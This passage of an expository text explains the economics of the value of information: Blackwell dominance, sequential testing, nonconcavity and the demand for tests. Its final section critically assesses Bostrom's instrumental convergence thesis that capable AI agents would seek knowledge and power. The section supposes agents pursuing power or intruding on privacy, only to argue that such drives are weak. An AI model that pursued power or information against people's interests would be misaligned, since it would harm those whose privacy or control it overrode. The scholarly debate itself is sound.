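Because a parallelogram is convex, we can draw a straight line that separates it from Y's point. The slope of the line gives the payoffs for a decision in which Y is worth more. If a faulty batch loses 200, a plan is worth 80*h* − 40*v*, which is at most 40 in the parallelogram and 60 at Y's point. The line 80*h* − 40*v* = 50 therefore separates them, and it represents the payoffs the firm started with.

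The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a general version of this proof. Suppose the available acts are announcements of B's possible results. An agent with B can announce the result it sees. Each way of choosing announcements corresponds to a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of each announcement in each state. If an agent with A could match B's probabilities in every state, its method would be a garbling of A into B. By assumption no such garbling exists, so B's point lies outside the set of points achievable with A. That set is closed and convex, so a flat surface separates it from B's point. The surface has one coefficient for each pair of an act and a state. If these coefficients are the utilities, B is strictly better than A.

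In *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, Börgers (2023) proves the same direction using a game. One player garbles A to imitate B, and the other picks the decision in which the imitation does worst.

### Checking a pair of tests

For two states and tests with two results, Blackwell gives a condition that is easy to check. Work out the probabilities that each test can lead to. One test is at least as good as another for every decision exactly when its lower probability is at least as low and its higher one at least as high. Blackwell starts from even chances, but any starting probability other than 0 or 1 gives the same ranking. The firm's 0.2 gives these figures:

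| Test | Probability of a fault after a pass | Probability of a fault after a fail | Value if a faulty batch loses 50 | Loses 200 | Loses 400 | Loses 1,000 | Loses 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 1 | 28 | 64 | 52 | 0 |
| X | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Y | 0.11 | 1 | 5 | 20 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The range for the 60% test lies inside each of the other three ranges, so the test is a garbling of each of the other tests and is never worth more than any of them. The other three ranges overlap, but none contains another, and each of those tests is the best choice for some size of loss. Even the 90% test is worth nothing to a firm that would lose 5,000, because a batch that passes it still has a 3% chance of being faulty.

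The condition works because the graph of the expected payoff from the firm's best act is convex. If one test's range lies inside another's, both ends of its chord lie on or below the wider chord, and so does the rest of it.

A ranking that holds for everyone can be very useful where it exists. Blackwell considers an investigator who wants to know whether two characteristics are unrelated or linked in a known way. Suppose 10% of people carry a gene variant and 30% have an illness. If these are unrelated, 3% of people have both, and if they are linked, 6% do. The investigator can check carriers or noncarriers for the illness, or check ill or healthy people for the variant. Checking only carriers is best for any decision and any sample size, because they are the rarest of the four groups. But whether it is better to check ill people or healthy people depends on the decision.

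### More than two states

With three states, even an almost useless test may not be a garbling of a very good one. Suppose a batch is equally likely to be of low, medium or high quality. A good meter reads "high" with probability 0, 0.5 and 1 respectively, and a poor one with probability 0.49, 0.5 and 0.52. For any garbling of the good meter, the probability for a medium batch must be halfway between the other two. For the poor meter, that would be 0.505, but it is 0.5, so the poor meter isn't a garbling of the good one.

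The poor meter is more valuable for a bet that pays 300 if the quality is low or high and loses 600 if it is medium. The bet is worth 0 with no information and after either reading on the good meter, so the good meter is worthless for this decision. After a "high" reading on the poor meter, the bet is slightly favorable, so the poor meter is worth 1.

Few people would ever face such a bet, so it is reasonable to ask for a ranking that covers only more ordinary decisions. The statistician Erich Lehmann proposed one in 1988. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* explains that his ranking applies to decisions in which each state has an ideal act, the ideal act increases with the state, and payoffs fall as the act moves away from the ideal. Setting a price according to quality is a typical example. The good meter is better for every decision of this kind. But Lehmann's ranking compares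 observations on two states at a time, so it can't help with X and Y, which concern only two states.

### When the better test is the wrong one to take

Blackwell's theorem assumes that the agent picks the best act after each result. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) shows that someone who follows a fixed rule may do worse with better data. Suppose a manager holds back every batch with a fault probability above 1/4, although the right threshold for the firm is 1/3. With a 55% test, the fault probability after a fail is 0.23, so the manager ships everything, for an expected payoff of 40. With the 60% test, that probability is 0.27, so the manager holds back batches that fail, and the expected payoff drops to 32. Uncertainty about which rule the manager will follow can sometimes restore the guarantee that better data does no harm, but only on average over the possible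 rules.

A ranking of two sources also depends on which states are listed. Ye points out that a 90% reliable weather forecast is more informative about the weather than an 80% reliable one, but not about what the 80% forecaster will say. If a customer will accept only batches that a particular laboratory has passed, that laboratory's verdict affects the firm's payoffs, so the firm may do better to get the verdict than to run a more accurate test.

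An agent's other information can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the 60% machine reads every batch perfectly but displays the wrong result at random 40% of the time, and the firm has a log of when this happens. The log alone contains no information about the batch. Together, the log and the machine make a perfect test, worth 40, while the 90% test is still worth 28 if its errors are independent of the log. A firm with the log should therefore choose the 60% machine.

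In *Comparisons of Signals*, Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2024) identify when one source is better than another whatever the agent wants and whatever other sources it has. Every result of the better source must reveal either the state or the other source's result. The 90% test doesn't meet this condition even if the firm produces the 60% result by tossing coins to alter the 90% result, because the 90% result doesn't reveal how the coins landed. Someone with a log of when the 60% result was wrong would still prefer the 60% result, since the log and that result together would reveal the state.

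## Deciding how much information to buy

A firm wants the most useful test when all tests are free, but when tests cost money, it wants the purchase that leaves it best off after paying, which may be a small one or none at all. If V(n) is the value of *n* observations and C(n) is their total cost, the firm should buy the number that maximizes V(n) − C(n), where *n* can be zero. Value and cost must be in the same units, so utility here is again proportional to money.

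People often apply this rule to one observation at a time. That can go badly wrong, as the firm's 60% test shows.

### Several tests bought together

Suppose the firm can buy only the 60% test, but can run it several times on the same batch. Each run is right 60% of the time, and errors are independent across runs.

Each fail multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each pass divides them by 1.5. The odds start at 0.2/0.8 = 1/4, and holding back is the better act when they exceed 1/2, so the results have to more than double the odds. One fail isn't enough, so a single test is worth nothing, but two fails multiply the odds by 2.25. However many tests the firm buys, it should hold back if fails outnumber passes by two or more.

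With two tests, both fail with probability (0.8 × 0.16) + (0.2 × 0.36) = 0.2. The batch is then faulty with probability 0.36, and shipping it is worth −8. Holding it back saves 8, so two tests are worth 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. The same method gives the other values:

| Tests | Value | Added by the last test | Value per test | Net value at a price of 1 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.80 | −0.4 |
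| 3 | 3.52 | 1.92 | 1.17 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 4.67 | 1.15 | 1.17 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 6.52 | 1.84 | 1.30 | 1.52 |
| 7 | 9.10 | 1.66 | 1.30 | 2.10 |
| 9 | 11.36 | 1.49 | 1.26 | 2.36 |
| 11 | 13.36 | 1.34 | 1.21 | 2.36 |
| 13 | 15.16 | 1.21 | 1.17 | 2.16 |

If each test costs 1, buying one or two loses money, but buying three or more, up to a limit of 20, makes money. The best number to buy is 11, which is very slightly better than nine.

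Now suppose an agent decides before each purchase whether the next test is worth its price. The first test is worth 0 and costs 1, so the agent doesn't buy it. Its probabilities stay the same, so it makes the same decision each time and never buys a test. Lowering the price to 0.01 wouldn't help, because that is still more than the first test is worth. Yet if someone gave the agent one free test and the result was a fail, the agent would value a second test at 3.6 and buy it.

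The fourth test in the table also adds less than the third or the fifth. A further test matters only if its result could change the firm's act. After three results, fails may lead by one, and another fail would then save the firm from a shipment worth −8. After four results, fails may lead by two, and a pass would then let the firm make a shipment worth 18. The second change is worth more, so each odd-numbered test adds more than the even-numbered one before it.

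### Stopping after any result

The firm does much better if it can see each result before paying for the next test. In the two-test case, if the first test passes, the firm will ship whatever the second shows, so it can skip the second. It needs the second test only if the first fails, which has probability 0.44. The plan is still worth 1.6 before testing costs, but its expected cost falls from 2 to 1.44, so the firm gains 0.16, whereas buying both tests in advance lost it 0.4.

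To find the best plan of this kind, let φ(p) be, as before, the expected utility of the best act at a fault probability of *p*, and let W(p) be the value of being at *p* with the option to keep testing at a price *c* per test. Then

W(p) = max{φ(p), −c + E[W(p′)]}

where p′ is the probability after one more test and E is the agent's expectation. The agent stops when φ(p) is at least as large as the other term. Because W appears on the right as well, that term covers the next test and every purchase that might sensibly follow it. An agent that prices one test at a time has in effect written φ(p′) there instead of W(p′).

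If each test costs 1, the firm should ship once passes lead fails by three, when the probability of a fault is about 0.07. It should hold back once fails lead passes by seven, when that probability is about 0.81. Between those points, it should buy another test. It will buy 14.5 tests on average, and the plan is worth 25.3 before testing costs and 10.8 after them, compared with 2.4 for the best advance purchase.

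So the rule for sequential sampling is to stop when no plan for continuing is worth its expected cost. The firm's past spending doesn't affect that comparison. If 20 tests have produced equal numbers of passes and fails, the firm faces the same decision as at the start, so testing is still worthwhile because it was worthwhile then.

### Observations that are worthless apart

Seeing results one at a time doesn't always give the agent a reason to keep buying. Suppose a laboratory tests the batch perfectly and reports the result as either A or B. It tossed a fair coin to decide which letter would mean "sound", and it sells the meaning of the letters in a separate envelope. The report and the envelope cost 10 each.

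Suppose a report on a batch is marked A or B, and a sealed envelope contains the key to which letter means the batch is faulty. The report alone is worth 0, since A and B are equally likely whether or not the batch is faulty. The envelope alone is also worth 0, since it contains no information about the batch. Together they make a perfect test, which is worth 40 and costs 20. An agent that values each separately buys neither. If it were given one for free, it would buy the other.

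This means that an agent has to value observations in groups, and twenty observations can be combined in more than a million ways. Checking every group is impractical, but an agent can usually spot the ones likely to matter, where one observation is needed to interpret another, such as a measurement and the instrument's calibration record.

Halpern and colleagues give an example in which each observation is worth more than the one before. An agent tries to guess a number from 1 to 100 and gets 100 for the right answer. It may first ask up to seven yes-or-no questions, each of which can halve the remaining possibilities. With no questions, a guess is worth 1. Each of the first six questions doubles that value, to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and then 64, and the seventh raises it to 100. At a price of 5 per question, the first adds 1 and the second adds 2, so neither seems worth asking, but all seven together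 cost 35 and add 99.

### Why the first small amount is worth nothing

These examples all have a *nonconcavity*, a range over which each extra unit of information is worth more than the one before. In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved that we should expect this under conditions that look fairly mild.

Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, restate the theorem. There are finitely many states and results, and a number θ measures how much information the agent buys. At θ = 0 every result has the same probability in every state, so the observation is useless. The theorem has two conditions:

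- The probability of each result in each state, P(r | s, θ), changes smoothly as θ rises from 0.
- The agent's best act after each result, d(r, θ), approaches a single act *b* as θ approaches 0, and *b* is the best act without information.

The expected utility of choosing after the observation is then

V(θ) = Σ<sub>s</sub> P(s) Σ<sub>r</sub> P(r | s, θ) u(d(r, θ), s)

and its slope at θ = 0 is zero. To see why, split the increase from V(0) to V(θ) into two parts.

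1. Let the agent switch to its new acts d(r, θ) while the results still have their old probabilities. Those results contain no information, so no plan based on them can beat *b*. This part is zero or negative.
2. Now let the probabilities of the results change to their new values. For very small θ, the agent does almost exactly *b* after every result, so in each state its payoff hardly depends on which result occurs. The probabilities of the results always add up to 1, so whatever one gains the others lose. Divided by θ, this part shrinks to zero.

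The slope is therefore at most zero. By Good's theorem it can't be negative either.

Savage's dial illustrates the theorem well because the agent adjusts its act to even the slightest evidence. If the two states are equally likely and a test has an accuracy of 1/2 + θ, the test is worth 4θ<sup>2</sup>. A 51% test is worth 0.0004, a 52% test four times as much, and a 60% test a hundred times as much. The agent gains almost nothing from the 51% test because it moves the dial only slightly and the test is wrong almost half the time. For the firm, which has only two acts, a test is worth nothing unless its accuracy exceeds 2/3.

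If V starts with a slope of zero and the slope never increases, V can never rise. So if some amount of the information has a positive value, the slope must increase somewhere, which means V is not concave.

Suppose each percentage point of accuracy above 50 has the same price. An agent that buys a little information loses money, and one that buys more may gain. Changing the units of information stretches or squeezes this initial dip in net gain but doesn't remove it. If the seller of tests for the dial measured information by θ<sup>2</sup>, its value would be a constant 4 per unit, but Chade and Schlee point out that the new units would also change the cost curve.

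### Where the theorem fails

The second condition fails for a firm that assigns a probability of 1/3 to a fault. This firm is undecided, so even a 51% accurate test would break the tie. A test with an accuracy of 1/2 + θ is worth about 133θ to it, so each percentage point of accuracy above 50%, including the first, is worth about 1.33. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* gives general bounds for such undecided agents and shows that the marginal value of the first small amount of information can be zero, positive and finite, or infinite, depending on the decision.

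The condition can also fail because of the kind of information for sale. Suppose an inspector has a probability θ of finding out for certain whether the batch is faulty, and otherwise learns nothing. Her inspection is worth 40θ to the firm, so its value rises at a constant rate from θ = 0. However small θ is, the firm holds the batch back if she finds that it is faulty, so its act after that result never approaches shipping. Chade and Schlee give a similar example, in which a small amount of information means a small chance of learning everything and the value is concave throughout.

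De Lara and Gilotte (2007), in *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, give a condition that depends only on the information. They define a quantity that measures, roughly, how fast the observation starts to move beliefs as θ rises from zero. If this quantity is zero, the first small amount of information has no marginal value, whatever the decision-maker's preferences. If it is positive, then under general assumptions the first small amount has marginal value for some decision. The quantity must be positive for the tests with an accuracy of 1/2 + θ, because the undecided firm gains from them at once. If the accuracy were 1/2 + θ<sup>2</sup>, the value of information would start with a slope of zero even for the undecided firm.

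Several economists have avoided the nonconcavity by measuring information by sample size. Chade and Schlee mention work by Richard Kihlstrom and Kenneth Arrow in which the observations follow a normal distribution and the value is concave. But Chade and Schlee also construct a decision with normal observations where every additional observation is worth more than the one before. The agent picks a number *a* of zero or more and gets 2*a* in one state and 2*a* − *a*<sup>2</sup> in the other. As it becomes surer of the first state, it picks larger numbers, and there is no limit to what it can win. Chade and Schlee grant that the conditions for the theorem are strong, but think some nonconcavity is hard to rule out in any general model.

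Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, is more optimistic. He measures the quantity of information by how far the observation moves the agent's probabilities on average, using any measure from a broad family that includes the expected fall in entropy. He assumes that the agent gets the most useful observation of each size. Under these assumptions, the value of information is concave throughout, and the first small amount has a positive marginal value, provided the agent has a real choice to make.

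The reason is that an agent can choose between observations at random. Suppose the best observation of 0.2 bits is worth 10. If an agent tosses a fair coin to decide whether to make it, the agent gets 0.1 bits and a value of 5 on average, so the best observation of 0.1 bits must be worth at least 5. The same argument works between any two amounts. In the firm's case, the 60% test yields about 0.019 bits and is worth nothing, while a 2.6% chance of a perfect test yields the same number of bits on average and is worth about 1.

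Whitmeyer also considers the reverse case, in which the agent always gets the *least* useful observation of each size. With finitely many acts, small amounts of information are then worthless from almost any starting probabilities. So whether a small purchase is worth making depends heavily on which observations are for sale. Whitmeyer's measure seems the natural one for an agent that can design its own inquiries, such as a scientist free to choose experiments, but the figures in the table still apply to a firm that can buy only 60% tests.

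### Why returns diminish in the end

The tests can't be worth more than 40, the value of perfect information, however many the firm buys. Their total value therefore can't keep rising by equal or growing amounts. From the third test on, each further *pair* of tests adds less than the pair before: 3.00, 2.58, 2.26, 2.01 and so on.

Moscarini and Smith (2002), in *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, show how fast the decline eventually becomes. They assume finitely many states and acts, and independent observations that the agent buys all at once. After many observations the agent will almost certainly choose the right act anyway. One more can help only if the results so far are misleading or evenly balanced, and the probability of that shrinks exponentially. The gap between the value of *n* observations and the value of perfect information is approximately

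kρ<sup>n</sup> / √n

where *k* depends on the agent's payoffs and starting probabilities, and ρ depends only on the test. The marginal value of another observation shrinks in the same way. (The exact result excludes tests whose results all carry evidence in equal steps, as a plain pass or fail does, so the firm's figures zigzag where the formula is smooth.)

For a test that is equally accurate in both states, ρ is twice the square root of the accuracy multiplied by the error rate. It is 0.98 for the 60% test and 0.6 for the 90% test. Since 0.98 to the 25th power is about 0.6, it takes roughly 25 of the 60% tests to match one 90% test in a large sample.

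This number also fills a gap left by Blackwell's theorem, which often can't rank two sources. Moscarini and Smith show that, for large enough samples, any agent prefers the source with the smaller ρ, even if neither source is a garbling of the other. The sample size required depends on the agent, so this result doesn't help someone who can buy only a few observations.

### Minimum purchases and sudden jumps

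A concave value would make demand simple. As the price fell, the agent would buy one test, then two, then three. Because of the nonconcavity, the firm behaves differently. These are the numbers of 60% tests it should buy in advance at various prices:

| Price per test | Tests bought | Total spent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.30 | 5 | 6.50 |
| 1.20 | 7 | 8.40 |
| 1.10 | 9 | 9.90 |
| 1.00 | 11 | 11.00 |
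| 0.10 | 79 | 7.90 |
| 0.01 | 173 | 1.73 |

The firm buys either no tests or at least five. A one-cent price cut can take it from none to five, because the highest value per test at any quantity is 1.303. To check a price, the firm can calculate the value per test for several quantities and buy nothing if the price is above the highest result. A firm with a budget of 2 should also buy nothing at a price of 1, even though it would gain from a larger purchase.

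In *The Demand for Information*, Keppo, Moscarini and Smith (2005) find the same pattern in a smoother model with two states, where information arrives in a continuous stream. The marginal value of information starts at zero, rises to a peak and then falls. As the price rises, demand suddenly drops to zero. They calculate that the minimum outlay on information averages more than 2.5% of the payoffs at stake.

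At low prices, by contrast, demand grows slowly. In the table, cutting the price from 0.10 to 0.01 adds 94 tests. Each further tenfold cut eventually adds about 113 tests under Moscarini and Smith's formula, so the seller's revenue shrinks toward zero. Moscarini and Smith also find that at low enough prices an agent buys fewer observations from a better source. The firm already does so at a price of 1, where it would buy 11 of the 60% tests but only five of the 90% tests.

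An agent that is nearly certain buys nothing. If the firm thought a fault had probability 0.1, no number of 60% tests bought in advance at 1 each would be worth the money. At 0.2 it would buy 11, and at 1/3, where it is undecided, it would buy 15. Keppo and colleagues (2008) therefore describe demand as hill-shaped, with none at either extreme. A firm that can stop after any result also buys nothing when it is nearly certain, but it would begin testing at 0.1, though not at 0.05.

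A large change in how much information an agent buys does not necessarily mean that its goals or beliefs have changed, because a slightly lower price can move it from buying none to buying a lot. An agent that declines to investigate may simply be confident, rightly or wrongly.

Chade and Schlee list wider effects that Radner and Stiglitz noted or that later economists found. People will tend to specialize in producing information, since one person may gain by buying ten tests even if ten people would each lose by buying one. Some markets where traders can buy information may have no set of prices at which supply equals demand.

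### The cost of reading

Free information can still take work to process. Suppose the firm has a stack of free reports, each from a 60% test, and reading one takes work worth 1. This is the same problem as buying tests one at a time, so the firm should again stop and ship once passes outnumber failures by three, however many reports remain unread.

Halpern and colleagues use this kind of case to explain why people give too much weight to first impressions. Their agent has to guess whether a hidden digit is 0 or 1. It has a list of signals that are each right more than half the time, and it loses a little utility for every one it reads. After enough signals, the expected benefit of reading the next one is smaller than that loss, so the agent ignores the rest of the list.

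The same reading cost can lead two people to opposite decisions. Suppose two managers separately read a stack of three passes followed by ten fails. The first starts with a fault probability of 0.2, sees three passes, and ships. The second starts at 0.27 and is still at 0.1 after the three passes, which isn't low enough to stop, so they read on. Nine fails later they are at 0.81 and hold the batch back. The first manager would have held it back too if they had read all 13 reports. Both followed the best policy for someone who has to pay for each report. People who ignore later evidence may not do so for this reason, but an observer can't call them irrational without knowing what reading costs them.

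Valuing observations one at a time is also appealing partly because working out W(p) takes effort. An agent with thousands of small decisions to make may do better with a crude rule, even if it sometimes fails to start buying information when it should.

### Free advice before costly research

Often an agent gets some information for free and then decides how much more to buy. For example, a doctor may see an AI system's risk score before deciding whether to order tests. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) prove in *Does AI Help or Harm?* that in such cases, free, accurate AI advice can make the final decision worse on average.

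In their main example, a patient is low-risk with probability 0.3, has a condition that makes treatment harmful with probability 0.6, or is severely ill with probability 0.1. Treatment is worth 1, −3 and 3 in these three cases, and no treatment is worth 0. The doctor can investigate before deciding, which lowers the payoff in proportion to the entropy the investigation is expected to remove. The AI system identifies severely ill patients perfectly but can't tell the other two groups apart.

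| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff of the final decision | 0.364 | 0.300 |
| Expected cost of investigating | 0.244 | 0 |
| Payoff minus cost | 0.120 | 0.300 |

Without advice, investigating is worthwhile for the doctor and identifies some of the low-risk patients who would benefit from treatment. With advice, the doctor treats every severely ill patient. The remaining patients are twice as likely to be harmed by treatment as helped, and the possible gain is too small to justify investigating. The doctor leaves them all untreated, and the quality of the final decision falls by 17.6%.

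Good's theorem still holds in this example, because the doctor's payoff minus the effort of investigating more than doubles. The doctor is right to accept the advice if that effort is the doctor's own. But a patient or hospital that sees only the treatment decisions will see them get worse. Before using the theorem to predict that free information will improve someone's choices, we need to ask whether their effort counts in the total.

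Chen and colleagues also find an example, using another measure of research cost, in which the advice lowers the payoff *minus cost* as well. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the advice isn't free information in the required sense. In their model, the cost of an investigation depends on the agent's beliefs when it begins. Advice that changes those beliefs can make later research more expensive, and so change the payoffs of the options that follow.

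Free advice can make the final decision worse on average only when there are at least three possible states. Chen and colleagues prove this for any acts and payoffs and for a broad class of research costs. A firm that cares only whether its batch is sound or faulty therefore doesn't face this risk, but a firm that must also find out which part is faulty may, because advice about one kind of fault can stop it from looking for another.

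Whenever some advice would harm the decision, advice can be made steadily more informative, starting from none, in a way that first lowers the quality of the decision and then raises it. Advice that reveals the state completely does no harm, since there is nothing left to investigate. The risk comes from advice that is good enough to stop people doing their own research but too coarse to replace it. Chen and colleagues recommend that anyone evaluating such a system record both what people decide and how often they order further tests or check the records after seeing its advice.

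## Judging whether the theorem implies a drive to acquire knowledge

The theorem holds whatever the agent's goals are. That makes it tempting to use it on agents whose goals we don't know, such as future AI systems. The argument goes like this:

1. Free information never lowers expected utility, whatever the agent wants.
2. So an agent with almost any goal has a reason to acquire knowledge.
3. Capable agents recognize their reasons and act on them.
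4. So capable agents with almost any goal will seek knowledge.

Line 1 is Good's theorem, which holds for agents that meet its premises. The conclusion is much stronger, because an agent with a drive to acquire knowledge seeks information across many situations and gives up other things to get it.

### Bostrom's version

The best-known statement of the idea is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He distinguishes final goals, which an agent values for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it values as means to final goals. His "instrumental convergence thesis" is that some instrumental goals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His examples include survival, resources, better technology and cognitive enhancement.

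Knowledge comes under cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning leads to better decisions, and for similar reasons, Bostrom writes, "agents will tend to instrumentally value many kinds of information". A footnote states the theorem. It adds that information has no value for you if you know it will never affect any of your decisions. It also warns that the formal model makes assumptions that are often false, such as that agents can't see into one another. (The firm that lost 10 because a trader knew it had tested its goods is a case in point.)

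Bostrom adds more qualifications in the main text. An agent may prefer to know less if knowledge takes time, effort or storage. It may need little knowledge of its own if it can ask reliable experts, and some agents may have ignorance of certain facts as a final goal. An agent may not even have good reason to make its probabilities consistent if it doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker who could use the inconsistencies to take its money. Bostrom gives the sea squirt as an example of a creature that stops needing to think. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain.

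Bostrom also avoids the word "drive". The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had written of "basic AI drives", meaning tendencies that an AI system will have unless someone counteracts them. Bostrom thinks the word wrongly suggests a felt urge. Most people have good reason to file a tax return, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

Bostrom's general claim is only that many agents will want many kinds of information. He makes a stronger claim only for an agent that has fairly unbounded goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence. Such an agent, if rational, would place a very high value on improving its own thinking.

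### Not losing is different from gaining

Line 2 of the argument doesn't follow from line 1, because an agent that can't lose by acquiring information may not gain by it either, and then it has no reason to acquire it.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, works out how much the theorem does support. He calls a probability distribution over final outcomes a "lottery", and compares situations by which lotteries the agent could bring about. Free information never removes a lottery from the agent's options, because the agent can ignore what it learns. This is Savage's argument about plans again, and Tarsney notes the connection with Good's theorem. He then defines three strengths of convergence for an agent with randomly generated utilities. A goal is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose it as not, strictly convergent if the agent is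 more likely to choose it than not, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1.

An observation that adds new lotteries to the old ones is strictly convergent. It is absolutely convergent only if it expands the agent's options in every direction, which is a demanding condition.

Tarsney gives no general figures for how much more likely the agent is to look, because the answer depends on how we generate its utilities. We can calculate figures for the firm by drawing utilities for four outcomes (shipping a sound batch, shipping a faulty one, holding back a sound one, holding back a faulty one) independently from the same bell curve. The probability of a fault is still 0.2, and the agent settles ties with a coin toss.

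| Free test | Share of random goals for which the test has positive value | Chance that the agent looks |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6% | 53% |
| 90% | 36% | 68% |
| Perfect | 50% | 75% |

Even a perfect test helps only half of the random agents. The other half would do the same thing whether the batch was sound or faulty, so they are indifferent to looking. Their coin tosses account for a third of the "chance that the agent looks" in the last row.

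### Worth having and worth pursuing

The coin tosses matter because any price, however small, ends them. If the perfect test costs almost nothing, half of the random agents buy it. That share falls to 34% when the price is a tenth of the bell curve's standard deviation, 16% when it is a quarter, and under 3% when it is half.

Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom's thesis moves from the claim that something would be valuable for an agent to have to the claim that the agent will probably pursue it. Being a billionaire might help Gallow get what he wants, but he is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the chance of failing. The theorem concerns only whether information is valuable to have, not whether an agent will pursue it. It covers only information that an agent gets without giving up anything it values, and pursuing something nearly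 always requires some sacrifice.

One common reply is that information would cost a superintelligent agent very little. Gallow answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes low costs is assuming something about its desires. This seems only partly right, because a faster machine reads a report in less time regardless of its desires. But it could also do more of other things it wants in that time, so we can't conclude that reading costs it little without knowing what else it might be doing. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to improve its mind would delay the milk.

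When an agent must give up acting to gather information, Tarsney's convergence result often doesn't apply. An agent that spends the day investigating gains some lotteries and gives up others it could have had by working. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all such choices can predict what a random agent will prefer. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, with the rest equally likely. An agent that finds nine outcomes fine and one terrible prefers to rule out the terrible one, while an agent that wants one outcome and finds the other nine worthless prefers the 25% chance. So predicting the choice requires knowing something about how the agent's utilities are distributed.

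Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the same two claims, calling them "Goal Realization" and "Goal Pursuit", and adds that agents usually have more than one goal. Money would help him with many things he wants, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He is writing about power, but the point also applies to knowledge. An agent that would benefit from reading your letters may leave them sealed because it also cares about your privacy.

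Thorstad also asks how much of a thing an agent will pursue. Glancing at a label before shipping a crate and dismantling the warehouse to look for faults are both ways of seeking information. The theorem gives some support to the prediction that an agent will do the first, but none to the prediction that it will do the second.

### Facts that matter only to some agents

Suppose the firm works for a client that pays 100 for every batch shipped, sound or not, and nothing for a batch held back. The firm will ship whatever the test result, so every test is worth zero, including the perfect test that was worth 40 when the firm bore the losses. The firm is as rational and capable as before, but its best decision no longer depends on whether the goods are sound.

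Agents that do want information may want different facts. Bostrom's examples of strange final goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the digits of pi. An agent counting the sand might want a survey of the beach, which would not help an agent calculating pi. Even when two agents face the same question, they may want different tests, since Blackwell's ranking leaves most pairs of tests unranked. Which knowledge an agent will seek therefore depends on its goals, which the argument was supposed to let us ignore.

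Some agents may care about looking itself. Gallow points out that Sia might prefer not to know what the future brings. He thinks that descriptions of outcomes for real agents should include what the agent did, so that the agent can have desires about that too. If we redo the calculation for the free perfect test this way, giving each outcome one random utility if the agent looked and a separate one if it didn't, the chance that it looks falls from 75% to about 54%.

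The chance stays a little above half because an agent that looks can still choose separately for each result. Gallow finds a similar general lean toward acts that leave more choices for later. Tarsney also expects a lean toward power to survive when agents have preferences about their own acts, because an agent we know nothing about is no more likely to dislike an act than to like it. The 54% figure probably understates the lean for realistic goals, since it assumes that having looked matters as much as what happens to the goods, but the lean is still far weaker than a drive.

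An agent may also avoid information when its goal doesn't mention knowledge. Evidential decision theorists, for example, will pay not to look inside Newcomb's opaque box. In Gallow's version of that case, Sia wants only paperclips. If it follows evidential decision theory and can't bind its later choices, it will give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction, because it expects to finish with 9 paperclips if it does so and none if it learns the prediction. So knowing an agent's exact goal isn't enough to tell whether it will seek information.

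### Always one more look

An agent with a drive to accept all free information could be useless. Suppose the firm can run the 60% test on a batch as often as it likes, for free and with no penalty for delay. Choosing now is worth 40. Choosing after 11 tests is worth about 53.4, and the value approaches its upper limit of 80 as the number of tests grows. But a firm that always runs another test never ships anything and gets 0.

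This firm is an example of the agent Skyrms imagined, which accepts every free look and never acts. Skyrms says that justifying the whole policy by applying the theorem to each look in turn is a kind of fallacy of composition.

Skyrms adds that a process of gathering information is free only if it has no chance of ending without a decision, or if the agent loses nothing by failing to decide. If there were a 10% chance that the firm would test forever, it would have to count an expected loss of 4, a tenth of the 40 it could have had by shipping at once. One remedy Skyrms suggests is to set a time limit and a default act for the agent to take if it hasn't decided by then.

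The theorem doesn't determine where the firm should set the limit. If testing is free, any limit can be improved by making it sufficiently later, so no limit is best. In practice the firm loses something by delaying, and that loss determines when to stop.

### People who pay for useless information

Some people want information that can't help them. Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, with two experiments of 40 participants each. In every round, a lottery paid either 20 cents or nothing, with equal probability. Before seeing the result, participants could choose between two sets of five cards, and then watched the cards turn over one by one. In the informative set, a majority of black cards meant a win and a majority of red cards meant a loss, while the colors in the other set were unrelated to the result.

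The experimenters told participants that their choice of cards couldn't affect the lottery. In the first experiment, everyone learned the result after 18 seconds anyway. The informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which the experimenters deducted only if the participant won. At a price of 5 cents, choosing it therefore cost 2.5 cents on average, out of expected winnings of 10 cents.

An agent that cared only about the money would be indifferent when the informative cards were free and would refuse them if they cost anything. Participants chose them on 43.95% of rounds in the first experiment and 42.89% in the second. When the cards were free, participants chose them significantly more than half the time, and some kept choosing them at every price. On average, participants gave up 2.87% of their available winnings in the first experiment and 2.75% in the second. Someone who always chose the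 informative cards would have given up 11.25%.

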